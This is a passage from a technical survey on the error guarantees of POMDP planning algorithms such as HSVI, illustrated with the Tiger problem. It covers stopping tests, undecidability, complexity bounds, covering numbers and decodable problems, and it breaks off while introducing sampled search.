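or 38r. Setting this equal to ε gives the test that Zhang and Zhang use, r ≤ ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). For ε = 1, the residual has to fall to 0.026.

Hansen's policy iteration can stop at a residual twice as large, ε(1 − γ)/γ, or 0.053. Its estimate is the exact value of a controller, so a backup never lowers it. The greedy policy is therefore worth at least the backed-up estimate, and the optimal value is at most 19r above that estimate.

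*Upper bounds on policy loss* derives a weaker guarantee by first bounding the distance from V* by r/(1 − γ), then substituting that bound into the formula for greedy policies. The result is 2γr/(1 − γ)², or 760r. A planner using this guarantee would have to run until the residual reached 0.0013. If the residual falls by only 5 per cent per round, that takes up to 59 more rounds for the same ε.

The residual test certifies the greedy policy at every belief without a separate upper bound, but the planner has to find the largest change in value over the whole belief space, which usually means solving linear programs. The final policy can also be better than required. Zhang and Zhang set ε = 0.01 on the Tiger problem, and their accelerated method stopped with a policy that the residual showed to be within 0.0007 of optimal. The method does many quick partial updates between tests, so it can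 get well below the target error before it checks again.

### The first action and other beliefs

The agent's first action can be suboptimal even when the gap is small. In the Tiger problem, listening at a lead of two loses only 0.70, so a plan that begins by listening can meet a target of ε = 1. A search can also prove which action is best while the gap is still wide, as the full Tiger search does at depth 31. Ross and colleagues therefore let a search stop either when the gap is at most ε or when it has ruled out every action but one.

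At beliefs other than b0, the local gap limits the loss of HSVI's policy. The certificate at b0 also limits the loss at beliefs that the agent may reach. Suppose the policy reaches belief b′ after t steps with probability p. Its loss at b′ contributes γᵗp times that loss to the total, and no other contribution is negative. If the loss at b0 is at most ε, then

loss at b′ ≤ ε/(γᵗp)

For instance, an agent that listens twice from even odds hears two growls from the left with probability 0.3725. If its policy is 1-optimal from even odds, its loss after those growls is at most 1/(0.9025 × 0.3725), or about 3.0. The bound is weaker for beliefs that are reached later or with lower probability.

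### Late and unlikely behaviour

The limit becomes useless when it exceeds the value range W, which is 2,200 in the Tiger problem. With ε = 1, this happens from t = 151 onward even when p = 1, the same depth that the truncation argument gave. An agent could follow the optimal policy for 151 steps and then do anything, and its policy would still be 1-optimal from even odds.

The exact figure for the Tiger problem is lower. An agent cannot be sure of meeting the tiger at every step, because opening a door moves the tiger at random. From even odds, the worst policy opens a door at every step and has a value of −900. The largest possible loss is about 983, which occurs when the agent knows where the tiger is, so 135 steps of optimal play are enough. If the agent listens forever afterwards instead of acting as badly as possible, 76 steps are enough.

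Search can produce such policies. When the fringe bound comes from always listening, the plan from a full search to depth 106 never opens a door after step 106. Its gap is 0.96, so it is certified for ε = 1.

Singh and Yee warn about this in tasks where the only aim is to reach a goal. If the discount factor is small enough, a policy that never reaches the goal may be worth almost as much as one that goes directly to it. Even at γ = 0.95, a single reward of 10 that is 60 steps away is worth only 0.46 at the start, so a policy that never collects it can be 1-optimal.

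Unlikely events have the same effect. After one step, the limit exceeds W if p is below 1/(0.95 × 2,200), or 1 in 2,090. Both growls in the Tiger problem are far more likely than that, but suppose an alarm sounds after the first action with probability 1 in 3,000. Even if the agent then acted as badly as W allows, the loss measured from the start would be at most 0.95 × 2,200/3,000 = 0.70. An otherwise optimal policy would therefore still be 1-optimal, whatever it did after the alarm. With two separate alarms, each with this probability, the combined loss could reach 1.39, so a certificate for ε = 1 would rule out a policy that responded to both alarms as badly as possible.

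## Which conditions does the guarantee need, and what fails without them?

Besides an exact model and a search order that is certain to stop, the guarantee needs four conditions:

| Condition | What the argument uses it for |
|---|---|
| The discount factor γ is below 1 | γ^D shrinks towards zero, so rewards beyond a large enough depth D hardly matter |
| Rewards have a largest and a smallest value | The value range W is finite, so γ^D W also shrinks towards zero |
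| There are finitely many actions and observations | A tree of any fixed depth is finite, and a backup can cover every branch |
| The starting bounds are valid | Backups preserve valid bounds, but they cannot be relied on to correct invalid ones before the search stops |

Every finite POMDP with γ below 1 meets the first three conditions, because its finite reward table has a largest and a smallest entry. Dividing those two rewards by 1 − γ gives valid starting bounds, so the guarantee covers every finite discounted POMDP.

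Bounded rewards are sufficient but not necessary. If the largest possible reward doubles at every step, the discounted terms can grow by a factor of 1.9 per step at γ = 0.95, and the total can be infinite. If the largest possible reward grows by only 2 per cent per step, the bound on the discounted terms still shrinks to 0.969 of its previous value at each step, and truncation works at a greater depth.

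### Invalid starting bounds

Suppose a planner uses an incorrect upper bound of 17 on the optimal value of Tiger from even odds. Its lower bound is 16.26, the value of the controller that opens a door at a lead of three. The gap is 0.74, so a search with ε = 1 stops immediately, although the controller's loss is 3.11. The controller that opens at a lead of two has a value of 19.37, which disproves the upper bound, but the search stops before evaluating it.

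The usual starting bounds assume that the expected reward is an average over states, so they can become invalid when the reward depends on the belief itself. Molloy restores a valid upper bound by finding a state-based reward that is at least as high as the original at every belief, then solving the fully observed problem with that reward. For agents that take an observer into account, *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that lower bounds containing the factor 1/(1 − γ) can be very loose when γ is close to 1, and suggests using a bound on the value of a chosen policy instead.

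### What goes wrong at γ = 1

Consider a problem with one belief and two actions. Waiting pays nothing and changes nothing. Trying pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5, and ends the problem. The optimal value is 0.5. If the starting bounds are 0 and 1, one backup raises the lower bound to 0.5. Each backup of the upper bound replaces U with

max { γU , 0.5 }

At γ = 0.95, U falls to 0.95 after one backup, 0.9025 after two, 0.513 after 13, and exactly 0.5 after 14. At γ = 1, U stays at 1, so the gap never falls below 0.5.

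At γ = 1, Bellman's equation becomes V = max { V, 0.5 }. Every number from 0.5 upwards satisfies it, so the equation no longer determines the optimal value.

The guarantee for greedy policies also fails at γ = 1. The lower bound of 0.5 is correct, and no backup lowers it. But under this bound waiting and trying are both worth 0.5, and a greedy agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait forever and earn nothing. The proof that a greedy policy achieves a uniformly improvable lower bound requires γⁿL to shrink to zero, and here it stays at 0.5.

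A small penalty for waiting can replace the discount. If the penalty is 0.01 per wait, U falls by 0.01 per backup and reaches 0.5 after 50 backups. The estimated value of waiting is then only 0.49, so the greedy agent tries.

### Goals with a cost for every step

In *Goal-HSVI*, Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee (2018) apply this idea to problems in which every action has a cost until the agent reaches a goal, and the agent tries to minimise its expected total cost. They assume that every action costs at least a positive amount c_min, that the goal is reachable from every state, and that the agent knows when it has reached the goal.

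Under these assumptions, an agent that chooses actions at random eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Let C be its largest expected cost from any state. An optimal policy costs at most C, so the search can limit its depth as follows:

1. The search follows the actions with the lowest optimistic cost. The optimistic cost at the root cannot exceed C.
2. Every step costs at least c_min. The probability that the search's plan is still running after T steps is therefore at most C/(c_min T), or its optimistic cost would exceed C.
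3. The search stops at depth T, where the gap may be as large as C. On all other paths it continues until the gap is at most ηε, where η is a chosen fraction below 1.
4. The root gap is at most the average of these gaps. It is at most ε if

T = (C/c_min) × (C − ηε)/((1 − η)ε)

With C = 100, c_min = 1, ε = 1 and η = 0.8, this depth is 49,600. A discounted search with a fringe gap of 100 needs a depth of 90 at γ = 0.95. Halving ε roughly doubles the depth for the goal problem but adds 14 levels to the discounted search. Horák and colleagues note that their limit can be unnecessarily large, so in practice they start with a small depth and increase it.

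Standard HSVI lacks such a limit. At γ = 1, its target gap of εγ^(−t) is ε at every depth, and a single trial can run forever. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can leave through one of two exits, each at an expected cost of about 50, or keep moving at a cost of 1 per step. Moving never lowers the expected cost of leaving, so the agent should leave at once. But HSVI starts with an optimistic estimate of 6 for the total cost, and each move leads to a new belief whose interpolated cost is also low. The estimated cost of moving never approaches 50, so HSVI never selects an exit during the trial.

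The guarantee also depends on the starting bounds. An agent that repeats one action may never reach the goal. Its expected cost is then infinite, and the gap between the bounds may stay infinite, so Horák and colleagues start from the random policy.

In their experiments, with ε = 2 and a 15-minute limit, the gap between the bounds closed on two of eight problems. On the navigation problem Hallway2, the policy's average cost in simulation was 29.2, while the bounds were still 13.4 and 66.4.

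The cost must be positive. Horák and colleagues report that if some costs can be negative, no algorithm can approximate the optimal cost in every such problem.

### Maximising the chance of reaching a goal

When the objective is only to reach a goal eventually, the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and no penalty along the way. Here too, waiting doesn't reduce the total reward, so the upper bound can stop decreasing before it reaches the optimal value.

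Adding a discount would make the search converge, but it would also change the objective, because a goal reached with probability p after n steps would count as only γⁿp. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* measures the effect by running SARSOP with several discount factors. Its tests include Refuel6, in which a vehicle with limited energy must reach a target without seeing its own position, and Grid-av 20, in which an agent must cross a 20-by-20 grid while avoiding obstacles.

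| Discount factor | Bounds on Refuel6 | Bounds on Grid-av 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.39 to 0.39 | 0.332 to 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.63 | 0.709 to 0.721 |
| 0.99999 | 0.20 to 0.98 | 0.781 to 0.782 |
| No discount, new algorithm | 0.672 to 0.672 | 0.782 to 0.783 |

At γ = 0.99, SARSOP closes the gap on Refuel6, but its upper bound of 0.39 is well below the true probability of 0.672. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces this error, but SARSOP then no longer closes the gap on Refuel6 within the 15-minute limit.

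The new algorithm avoids discounting by changing how it computes upper bounds. It merges repeated beliefs into a graph and keeps the upper bounds at the fringe fixed. Occasionally it resets the upper bounds inside the graph to the lower bounds, then repeats the backups until the values stop rising. This prevents a belief that leads back to itself from keeping a high upper bound that the fringe doesn't support. In the example with one belief, the reset sets U to 0.5, and further backups leave it there.

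The bounds are always valid. The lower bound converges to the optimal probability if some finite-memory policy attains it, but on some problems the upper bound never converges.

No algorithm can remove this limitation for all POMDPs. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that no algorithm can always distinguish a best probability of reaching the target above 2/3 from one below 1/3. The paper also gives an algorithm that approximates this probability to any precision for a restricted class of POMDPs. In this class, the current state, action and observation together determine the next state, so an agent that learns the state never loses track of it.

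The Tiger problem belongs to this class if opening a door ends the game. If listening is free and there is no discount, the agent can wait for a lead of any size before opening a door. A larger lead always gives a better chance of finding the prize, but an agent that listens forever never finds it. The optimal value is therefore 1, and no policy attains it. A policy within 0.01 of optimal still exists, because opening at a lead of three succeeds with probability 0.995.

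The opposite objective, staying out of bad states forever, is easier to approximate. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a result that the best probability of staying safe can be approximated to any precision in every POMDP. However, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) states that whether this probability meets a given threshold is undecidable, and it approximates the problem with a discounted one.

### A fixed number of steps

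If a problem ends after N steps, the value at the fringe of a full depth-N tree is exactly zero because no rewards lie beyond it. Both bounds at the root therefore equal the optimal value, even at γ = 1. For the three-step Tiger problem, the optimal value is 2.72 at γ = 1 and 2.31 at γ = 0.95.

The policy must depend on how many steps remain. Suppose the first two growls in a four-step Tiger problem without a discount come from the same side. With two steps left, opening a door immediately and then listening is worth 5.68, while listening again and then opening a door only if the third growl comes from the same side is worth 6.62. With the same belief but only one step left, the agent should open a door.

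### Infinitely many actions or observations

When an action is a number on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, a finite tree cannot include every action. Searching a finite selection still gives a valid lower bound but not an upper bound, since an action left out of the search might be much better.

A limit on how fast the value changes between similar actions solves this problem. Suppose actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and the optimal value of taking an action once, Q*(b, a), changes by at most K per unit of a. If the planner keeps actions at a spacing of h, one of them is always within h/2 of the best action. Using the nearest one at every step loses at most

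Kh / (2(1 − γ))

in total. For K = 10 and γ = 0.95, a spacing of 0.01 limits this loss to 1, so 101 actions are enough. The planner can add this amount to an upper bound for the finite problem to obtain an upper bound for the original one.

Continuous observations need a different treatment because the agent does not choose them. For example, in a Tiger problem where growls vary in clarity, one growl might take the agent from even odds to between 70 and 99 per cent sure of the tiger's side, and 85 per cent sure on average. An agent that ignores clarity and notes only which side each growl seems to come from faces the standard problem, so 19.37 is a lower bound on the optimal value.

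For an upper bound, the planner can replace the real sensor with one that leaves the agent either exactly 70 or 99 per cent sure. The average is still 85 per cent if the 99 per cent result occurs in about 52 per cent of cases. This sensor is at least as informative as the real one, because adding noise to its reports could reproduce the real growls. It has only four possible observations, two for each side. Dividing the range of clarity into narrower intervals brings the two bounds together. Many planners sample observations instead, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

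A finite grid can also replace the continuum of beliefs. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) does this for the probability of becoming certain, within T steps, that the state is one of a set of targets. It rounds each belief to a grid with steps of 1/k, where k is (T + 1)|S|/ε rounded up and |S| is the number of states. Each rounding moves the belief by at most ε/(T + 1). For two states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, k is 220. Rounding keeps the same set of possible states, because the value is guaranteed to change gradually only among beliefs that share that set.

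### Why an undecidable problem can still be approximated

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that the policy-existence problem for infinite-horizon POMDPs, which asks whether some policy is worth more than a given threshold, is undecidable with or without discounting. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) cites Madani et al.'s 2003 journal paper for the discounted result, which it formulates as saying that no algorithm can decide for every discounted POMDP and threshold c whether V*(b0) > c. Whether an algorithm can always decide if V*(b0) ≥ c is still open.

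A short construction shows why the first question remains undecidable with discounting. A probabilistic automaton reads a word letter by letter and moves at random between its states. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) uses the standard result that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some word with probability above one half. In the construction, the automaton's state becomes the hidden state of a POMDP, and each letter becomes an action with a reward of 0. The agent observes nothing and can stop at any time, earning 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and −1 otherwise.

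If the automaton accepts an n-letter word with probability p, entering that word and then stopping is worth γⁿ(2p − 1), which is positive exactly when p > 1/2. Never stopping is worth 0, so V* > 0 if the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and V* = 0 otherwise. An algorithm that could always decide whether V* > 0 would therefore solve the undecidable automaton problem. The construction does not show that the question of whether V* ≥ 0 is undecidable, because V* ≥ 0 always holds here.

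A search can still compute V* to within any ε above zero. Suppose the only words that pass the test have 200 letters and p = 0.51. The optimal value is then about 0.0000007, so a search with ε = 0.001 may return the interval from 0 to 0.001, which is correct whether or not such a word exists.

To decide whether V* is above a threshold c, a planner can repeat the search with smaller and smaller values of ε. The lower bound eventually rises above c if V* is above c, and the upper bound eventually falls below c if V* is below c. In the Tiger problem with starting bounds of −20 and 200, a full search to depth 125 is certain to show that V* is above 19. But if V* equals c, the bounds close in on c from both sides and the interval between them always contains c, so the bounds alone can never rule out that V* is slightly above c.

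The undecidability result rules out only a method that works for every POMDP, so equality may still be provable by other means in particular cases. For example, the optimal Tiger value satisfies a few linear equations, so a planner can solve them and compare the exact value with any threshold.

The same distinction applies to some measures of risk. Latha and colleagues prove that the corresponding threshold question is undecidable for conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average result over a chosen fraction of cases, taken from the worst. Conditional value-at-risk can still be approximated to any precision, because cutting off the later rewards changes the total of every run, not just the average, by a limited amount. In the Tiger problem, the rewards after step 149 can change any run's discounted total by at most 1.

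Some of the literature appears to contradict these results. The 1999 abstract by Madani and colleagues ends by extending its findings to "corresponding approximation problems". *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) states that finding even near-optimal solutions is undecidable for discounted POMDPs. This is wrong if "near-optimal" means within a fixed additive margin ε, because a finite-depth search finds such a policy.

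Without discounting, approximation can be impossible. The result that Fijalkow and colleagues cite comes from automata that either accept some word with probability above 2/3 or accept every word with probability below 1/3. With γ = 1, the construction above gives an optimal value above 1/3 in the first case and exactly 0 in the second, so an estimate within 0.1 would settle which case holds. With γ = 0.95, the factor 0.95ⁿ can make the difference smaller than any fixed margin, because the required word may be arbitrarily long.

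Lusena and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for average reward over an infinite horizon. A long-run average does not depend on any finite number of early rewards, so cutting off the later rewards does not work.

Even with discounting, a bound on relative error cannot always be guaranteed. An algorithm that always guaranteed a percentage error could determine whether V* is positive, and the automaton construction shows that no algorithm can always do this. The problem does not arise if no reward is negative, because V* is then positive exactly when the agent can reach some positive reward, which a planner can check from the list of possible transitions. If V* is positive, the search can continue until the gap is at most half the lower bound, which guarantees a policy within 50 per cent of optimal.

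## How much computation does the guarantee cost?

The search depth grows only with the logarithm of W/ε, but the number of beliefs grows exponentially with the depth. Each belief has |A||O| successors, so a full tree has (|A||O|)^D beliefs at depth D. With the depth formula in place of D, that is about

(W/ε)^x, where x = ln(|A||O|) / ln(1/γ)

In the Tiger problem |A||O| is 6 and x is about 35, so halving ε multiplies the size of the tree by about 30 billion. The discount factor matters even more. With the same rewards, ε = 1 and nothing better than the value range at the fringe, the figures are:

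| Discount factor | Depth | Exponent x | Beliefs at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67 | 17 | about 10^52 |
| 0.95 | 151 | 35 | about 10^117 |
| 0.99 | 926 | 178 | about 10^720 |

A tree of a billion beliefs reaches only depth 11. With starting bounds of −20 and 200, searching to that depth reduces the gap between the bounds from 220 to 125.

### Merging equal beliefs

Almost all of the 10^117 beliefs are duplicates, because the lead k can take only the 303 values from −151 to 151 within 151 steps. A search that stores each lead once per level needs one backup for each of the 2d + 1 possible leads at depth d. Over depths 0 to 150, the search makes 151², or 22,801, backups and gives the same result as the full tree.

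Small changes to the problem make merging less effective. If the agent hears the tiger correctly with probability 0.85 when it is on the left and 0.80 when it is on the right, a left growl and a right growl no longer cancel. The belief then depends on how many of each the agent has heard, and 11,628 different beliefs can occur within 151 steps. The number is still small because the order of the growls doesn't matter.

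If the tiger also moves while the agent listens, the agent's belief also depends on the order of the growls. Suppose the accuracy is the usual 0.85 and the tiger switches doors with probability 0.05 before each growl. After a left growl and then a right growl, the agent is 44 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left. After the same growls in the opposite order, it is 56 per cent sure. Different histories now generally lead to different beliefs, and there are about 3 × 10^45 sequences of 151 growls. Many of these beliefs are almost equal, but a search that merges only identical beliefs must still handle them separately.

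### What complexity theory rules out

No known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every POMDP, and there are strong reasons to think none can. The central result is for a POMDP that runs for as many steps as it has states. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy that can use the full history has an expected total reward above zero. Lusena and colleagues credit this result to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) and to later work by Mundhenk and colleagues.

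PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. The POMDP question is in PSPACE because a depth-first search stores only one path of the tree at a time, however long the search takes. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this question would yield one for every problem in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

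A construction in the same paper helps explain why the problem is hard. It turns a logical formula into a POMDP in which the agent and chance take turns setting the variables to true or false. The agent must then give the values again as the process goes through the formula. The process has stored one variable and a value for it from the start, so it can sometimes detect a changed answer. Because the agent never learns which variable is stored, it has to remember all the values. Finding its best policy amounts to finding the best strategy in a game against chance, which is itself PSPACE-complete.

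Allowing some error does not help in general. Lusena and colleagues prove that unless P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the optimal value to within a fixed percentage for all finite-horizon POMDPs with non-negative rewards. The theorem concerns the value rather than a policy because a policy written as a table of histories can be exponentially large. The same result holds for any fixed additive margin, with or without discounting, by the rescaling argument that links percentage and additive margins.

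Simpler policies are also hard to find. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for rules that map the latest observation to an action can guarantee finding a rule within a fixed percentage of the best one, or a rule at least as good as the average one.

Whether these hardness results apply to an additive ε with discounting depends on which quantities may grow with the problem. If γ and W/ε stay fixed, D is fixed too, and a full search takes time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations. The hardness results then do not apply, but for the Tiger values of γ and W/ε the polynomial has degree 151 in |A||O|.

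The problem becomes hard again if the rewards can grow. To extend one of their proofs to discounted problems, Lusena and colleagues multiply the final reward by γ^(−T), where T is the number of steps before it arrives. At γ = 0.95 and T = 1,000, the factor is about 2 × 10^22. Multiplying W by γ^(−T) adds exactly T levels to the depth given by the formula, so the search must go as deep as it would without a discount. Letting γ approach 1 as the problem grows has a similar effect. With γ = 1 − 1/n, a reward n steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value when n is large.

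These theorems all concern the worst case over a class of problems. A particular POMDP may have structure that makes it much easier to solve, and several later results identify conditions that make this possible.

### Covering the reachable beliefs

If two beliefs are close, their optimal values are close too, so a search can reuse a value it has already computed for a nearby belief. Hsu, Lee and Rong use this in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* to bound the running time. They measure the distance between two beliefs as the sum of the absolute differences in their state probabilities. If the distance is at most δ, the optimal values differ by at most δR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest absolute reward.

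Their algorithm searches the tree depth-first and keeps a list of evaluated beliefs for each level. When it meets a belief within δ of one on the list, it copies the value and turns back. Otherwise it searches below the new belief and adds it to the list. There are two sources of error:

- Copying adds at most δR/(1 − γ) at each level. After discounting, all levels together contribute at most γδR/(1 − γ)² at the root.
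- Cutting off the tree at depth h contributes at most γ^h R/(1 − γ).

Setting each part to ε/2 gives

δ = (1 − γ)²ε / (2γR) and h = ln(2R/((1 − γ)ε)) / ln(1/γ)

The width of the search now depends on the covering number C(r), the smallest number of balls of radius r needed to cover every reachable belief. For fixed numbers of states, actions and observations, the running time is at most proportional to h × C(δ/2)². The covering number is squared because the search compares each new belief with those already on the list.

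For the Tiger problem with ε = 1, δ is about 0.000013 and h is 162. Fifteen balls of radius δ cover the infinitely many leads, because every lead beyond seven is within δ of a lead of seven. The search therefore keeps at most 15 beliefs per level, or about 2,400 in all. In the version where the tiger moves, at most about 152,000 beliefs can lie at least δ from one another, so the search keeps up to 25 million over all levels. That number is manageable, unlike 10^45 histories.

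These numbers are low largely because the problem has only two hidden states, so a single probability describes each belief. In general, the number of balls needed to cover the whole belief space grows exponentially with the number of states. Hsu and colleagues look for problems whose reachable beliefs can be covered with far fewer balls. In Tag, the robot always sees its own position on a grid of 29 cells and is uncertain only about the target. The reachable beliefs span at least 860 dimensions, almost as many as the 870 states, but each belief involves only one robot position, so the set is more like a union of 29-dimensional spaces.

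This makes the bound much smaller, but it is still very large. Even with a radius of 0.1, which is far too coarse for a useful margin, Hsu and colleagues' general formula for observed variables gives a bound of about 10^73 balls for a grid of this kind. The bound helps explain why Tag is easier than its 870 states suggest, but we cannot use it to predict that a good solver needs only a few seconds. The covering number has some empirical support as a way of comparing problems. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that it measures difficulty far better than the number of states does on several small benchmarks.

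The theorem gives an estimate of V*(b0), not a policy. Hsu and colleagues compute a policy with a loss of at most ε using a randomised algorithm, which succeeds with a chosen probability and needs a finer cover. At γ = 0.95, the radius in its time bound is 80 times smaller than the theorem's.

An optimal policy may reach only a small part of the reachable space. Hsu and colleagues show that, given a small cover of that part, the value can be approximated in polynomial time. Without the cover, approximating the value to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard, even when a small cover exists. The hard part is finding the beliefs that an optimal policy reaches, which SARSOP tries to do using its bounds.

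### Coarser spacing at greater depth

With a uniform δ, beliefs at depth 100 are sampled as densely as beliefs near the root, although discounting makes errors at depth 100 matter much less. Smith and Simmons let the distance between sampled beliefs grow in proportion to γ^(−pt), where t is the fewest steps in which the agent can reach the belief and 0 ≤ p < 1. Setting p = 0 gives uniform spacing.

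A larger p loosens the error bounds, which behave as if the discount factor were γ^(1−p), a value closer to 1. At γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, this value is about 0.975. To guarantee the same loss in this case, the spacing at the root must be about eight times finer than uniform spacing, and it becomes coarser than uniform spacing only after about 81 steps.

The rule ignores how likely the agent is to reach a belief. Smith and Simmons first tried to allow coarser spacing at improbable beliefs as well, but they could not make their convergence proof work. They add that treating all possible transitions alike hurts performance in practice, so the theory leaves out likelihood information that good solvers use.

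Grover and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Adaptive Belief Discretization for POMDP Planning*, use a separate grid at each depth d, with spacing proportional to γ^(−d), which divides the permitted error evenly among the levels. The first grid must be finer than the uniform grid of Hsu and colleagues by a factor of h(1 − γ), which is about eight for the Tiger numbers. The two spacings are equal at about depth 41, and the adaptive one is hundreds of times coarser at the bottom of the tree.

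The adaptive scheme saves computation because the search reaches few beliefs near the root, where the grids are finest. Only one belief occurs at depth 0 and at most |A||O| at depth 1, so the fine grids stay almost empty, and the coarse grids apply where the tree is widest. If the search had to store every grid point at every level, both schemes would need the same total for a two-state problem, and the adaptive scheme would need more for problems with more states because its first grids are so fine.

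### Observations that identify the state

Another way to make planning easier is to require informative observations. Golowich and colleagues (2022) call this condition observability. For any two beliefs, the distance between the probability distributions they give for the next observation must be at least a fixed fraction κ of the distance between the beliefs. In the Tiger problem, κ is 0.7 for listening, the difference between the probabilities of a correct observation (0.85) and an incorrect one (0.15). It is zero for opening a door, because the sound that follows carries no information.

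*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces this with a weaker condition. A problem is ρ-decodable if some rule guesses the state correctly from the latest observation alone with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For listening, guessing that the tiger is on the side of the growl gives ρ = 0.85. A random guess gives ρ = 1/|S| even with a useless sensor, so the condition is useful only when ρ stays well above 1/|S| as the number of states grows. In Tag, if the target is not in the robot's cell, it may be in any of 28 others, so ρ is only 1/28.

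The planning algorithm works as follows:

1. It adds the guess to the observation. The proof treats each step as revealing the state with probability ρ/2, although the agent cannot tell when this happens.
2. The probability that no revelation occurs in L consecutive steps is (1 − ρ/2)^L, so a moderate L makes it negligible.
3. If the agent knew when the last revelation occurred, the guess at that time and everything since would determine its belief. It therefore stores the last L steps, together with a probability for each possible time of the last revelation.
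4. The algorithm rounds these probabilities to a grid and computes the best action for each combination, working back from the last step.

The theorem covers problems with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between 0 and 1 that depend on the observation. A discounted problem with such rewards fits once the planner cuts off the later ones, because the reward function may change from step to step. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is at most

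(C₁|A||O||S|H/ε)^(C₂ ln(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. Such a bound is called quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with a logarithm of the problem's size. In a full tree, the exponent is H itself.

The advantage appears only in large problems. The Tiger problem has three actions, two observations, two states and 151 steps. With ρ = 0.85 and a margin of 1/110 of the largest reward, the proof sets L to 38, and its limit on the number of stored combinations exceeds 10^350, far more than the 10^117 beliefs in the full tree. But doubling the number of steps squares the size of the tree and adds only three or four steps to L.

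Observability with constant κ implies decodability with ρ = κ²/9, so the new theorem also covers observable problems. Dobson and colleagues show that a linear programme finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas computing the best κ is NP-hard. The earlier algorithm has a better running time on some observable problems, for instance when H is large.

A polynomial-time algorithm for all such problems is unlikely. Golowich and colleagues constructed observable problems with constant κ on which achieving even a margin of 0.1 requires quasi-polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis, a widely used assumption, states that solving certain logical formulas takes exponential time. The problems they constructed are also decodable, so the limit applies under both conditions.

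### Policies that use only recent history

When old information loses its value, the agent can choose its actions based on a window of its last m actions and observations. The planner then solves an ordinary decision problem whose states are the possible windows. This approach relies on filter stability: two agents with different starting beliefs come to nearly the same belief after enough shared actions and observations. Dobson and colleagues cite work by Kara and Yüksel as an example of the approach.

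Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, give an explicit bound for discounted problems. They assume that every action can lead from any state to any other with probability at least α, and that every observation has probability at least β in every state. With rewards between −1 and 1, the window contributes at most

4(1 − |S|αβ)^(m−1) / (1 − γ)²

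to the loss. Their full bound has a second part, for estimating the model from data, which a planner with a known model does not need.

The window is useful only if it is shorter than the ordinary search depth, which requires |S|αβ to be larger than about 1 − γ. The Tiger problem in which the tiger switches doors with probability 0.05 does not meet this condition, because α = 0.05 and β = 0.15, so |S|αβ is only 0.015. With the rewards rescaled, the formula requires a window of 755 steps to guarantee a loss of at most 1, five times the depth of the full search.

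The bound can greatly overestimate the window needed. Suppose the tiger moves to a random door before every growl. Earlier growls are then useless, so a window of one step is enough, but the formula still gives 72 steps.

The standard Tiger problem does not meet the assumptions, because the tiger never moves while the agent listens, but a short window still works well. Under the optimal policy, each pair of growls after an opened door either leads to another opening or cancels out, and it cancels with probability 0.255. The agent therefore listens ten times in a row without opening a door only about once in 930 attempts. In nearly all other cases, a window of ten steps contains everything the agent needs.

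### Bounds before the search and gaps during it

The theorems above bound the amount of computation before the search begins, so they must cover the worst problem that meets their assumptions. A search that maintains upper and lower bounds on the optimal value can stop as soon as the gap between them is at most ε, even if no theorem guaranteed that it would stop by then.

Better starting bounds reduce even the worst case. Bounds of −20 and 200 shrink the bottom level of the full Tiger tree from 10^117 to about 10^82 beliefs, and the best pair of bounds considered earlier shrinks it to about 10^47.

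*Covering Number for Efficient Heuristic-based POMDP Planning* proves a more detailed result about starting bounds. A search can ignore an action whose starting upper bound is below the belief's optimal value, and it can stop at a belief at depth d if the gap between its starting bounds is at most ε/γ^d. It can then estimate V*(b0) to within 2ε in time polynomial in the covering number of the remaining beliefs. In the Tiger problem, the tighter informed bound rules out opening a door when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either one, so the part of the search tree below that action adds nothing to the covering number. A planner cannot work out the remaining set in advance because it depends on the optimal values that the search is meant to find.

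Merging equal beliefs can close the measured gap after far fewer expansions than the tree size suggests. Suppose a Tiger search stores each lead once, gives every unexpanded lead the bounds −20 and 200, and repeats its backups until the values settle. After it expands the 49 beliefs with leads of up to 24 on either side, both bounds at even odds converge to 19.37.

The upper bound at a lead of 25 is still 200, but this loose bound no longer affects the root. This is because an agent with a lead of two would need about 33 more listens on average to reach a lead of 25, and the delay and listening penalties make that worth less than opening a door at once. Bringing the gap at even odds down to 1 takes at most 106 rounds of backups over the 49 beliefs, or about 5,200 backups in total.

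## Can a search that samples outcomes give the same guarantee?

An exact backup updates the belief for every possible observation, which is impractical when there are many states or observations. In *DESPOT*, Somani, Ye and colleagues (2013) note that a single belief update can take time quadratic in the number of states. For the RockSample problem with 12,545 states, that could mean about 157 million multiplications. In Laser Tag, where a robot uses a noisy laser sensor to find and tag an opponent, there are about 1.5 million possible observations.

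Many planners therefore draw a limited number of outcomes from a simulator and average over those. The average is usually close to the true expected value, but it can be too high or too low, so it proves neither an upper nor a lower bound on V*. Claims about such planners come in three strengths:

- **Certain.** The loss is at most ε, or V* lies between two computed numbers, whatever the planner happened to draw.
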